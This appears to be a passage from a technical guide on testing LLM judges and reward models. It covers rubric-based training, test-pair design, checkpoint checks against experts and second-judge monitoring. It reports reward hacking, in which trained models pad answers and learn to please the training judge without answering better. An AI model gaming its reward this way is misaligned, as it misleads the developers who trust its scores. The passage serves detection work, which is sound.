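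Many developers now train with rubrics, where the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. Overoptimisation happens here too, and a stronger judge does not fully prevent it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original without it. The rubric rewarded answers for covering more points and did little to penalise padding, factual errors and irrelevant material. A judge that agrees perfectly with experts on every criterion could still train a worse model if the criteria leave out something the experts care about.

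### Matching the pairs to the use

If the judge will rank systems, the test pairs should come from many systems, including ones as close in quality as those to be ranked. The tester should then compare the win rates that the judge and the experts give each system. This does not always take many labels. In the example at the start of this section, 100 labelled pairs would be enough to identify the judge that favours B, because all 15 of its errors go the same way. Random errors would all go the same way in fewer than one in 2,000 tests.

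If the judge will choose among good answers, the test pairs should be close calls, drawn from several answers to the same prompt by the model whose output the judge will select. Recovery is a better headline figure than the agreement rate here, because missing the one excellent answer matters far more than misordering two nearly equal ones.

For training, the test also has to include answers generated after the builder collected the pairs. A developer can do a short training run, take the answers the reward model scores highest, and have experts compare them with the original model's answers to the same prompts. If the score has risen but the experts don't prefer the new answers, the reward model is overrating something. Repeating this at several checkpoints shows when the problem began. About 100 prompts per checkpoint are enough to catch a collapse but not a slow decline.

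Between these checks, a second judge is a cheaper way to detect problems. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the answers every 20 training steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one grades more generously. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge rather than to answer better. Both judges can make the same mistake, which the second judge may then miss, so the experts' time is best spent on answers that both score highly.
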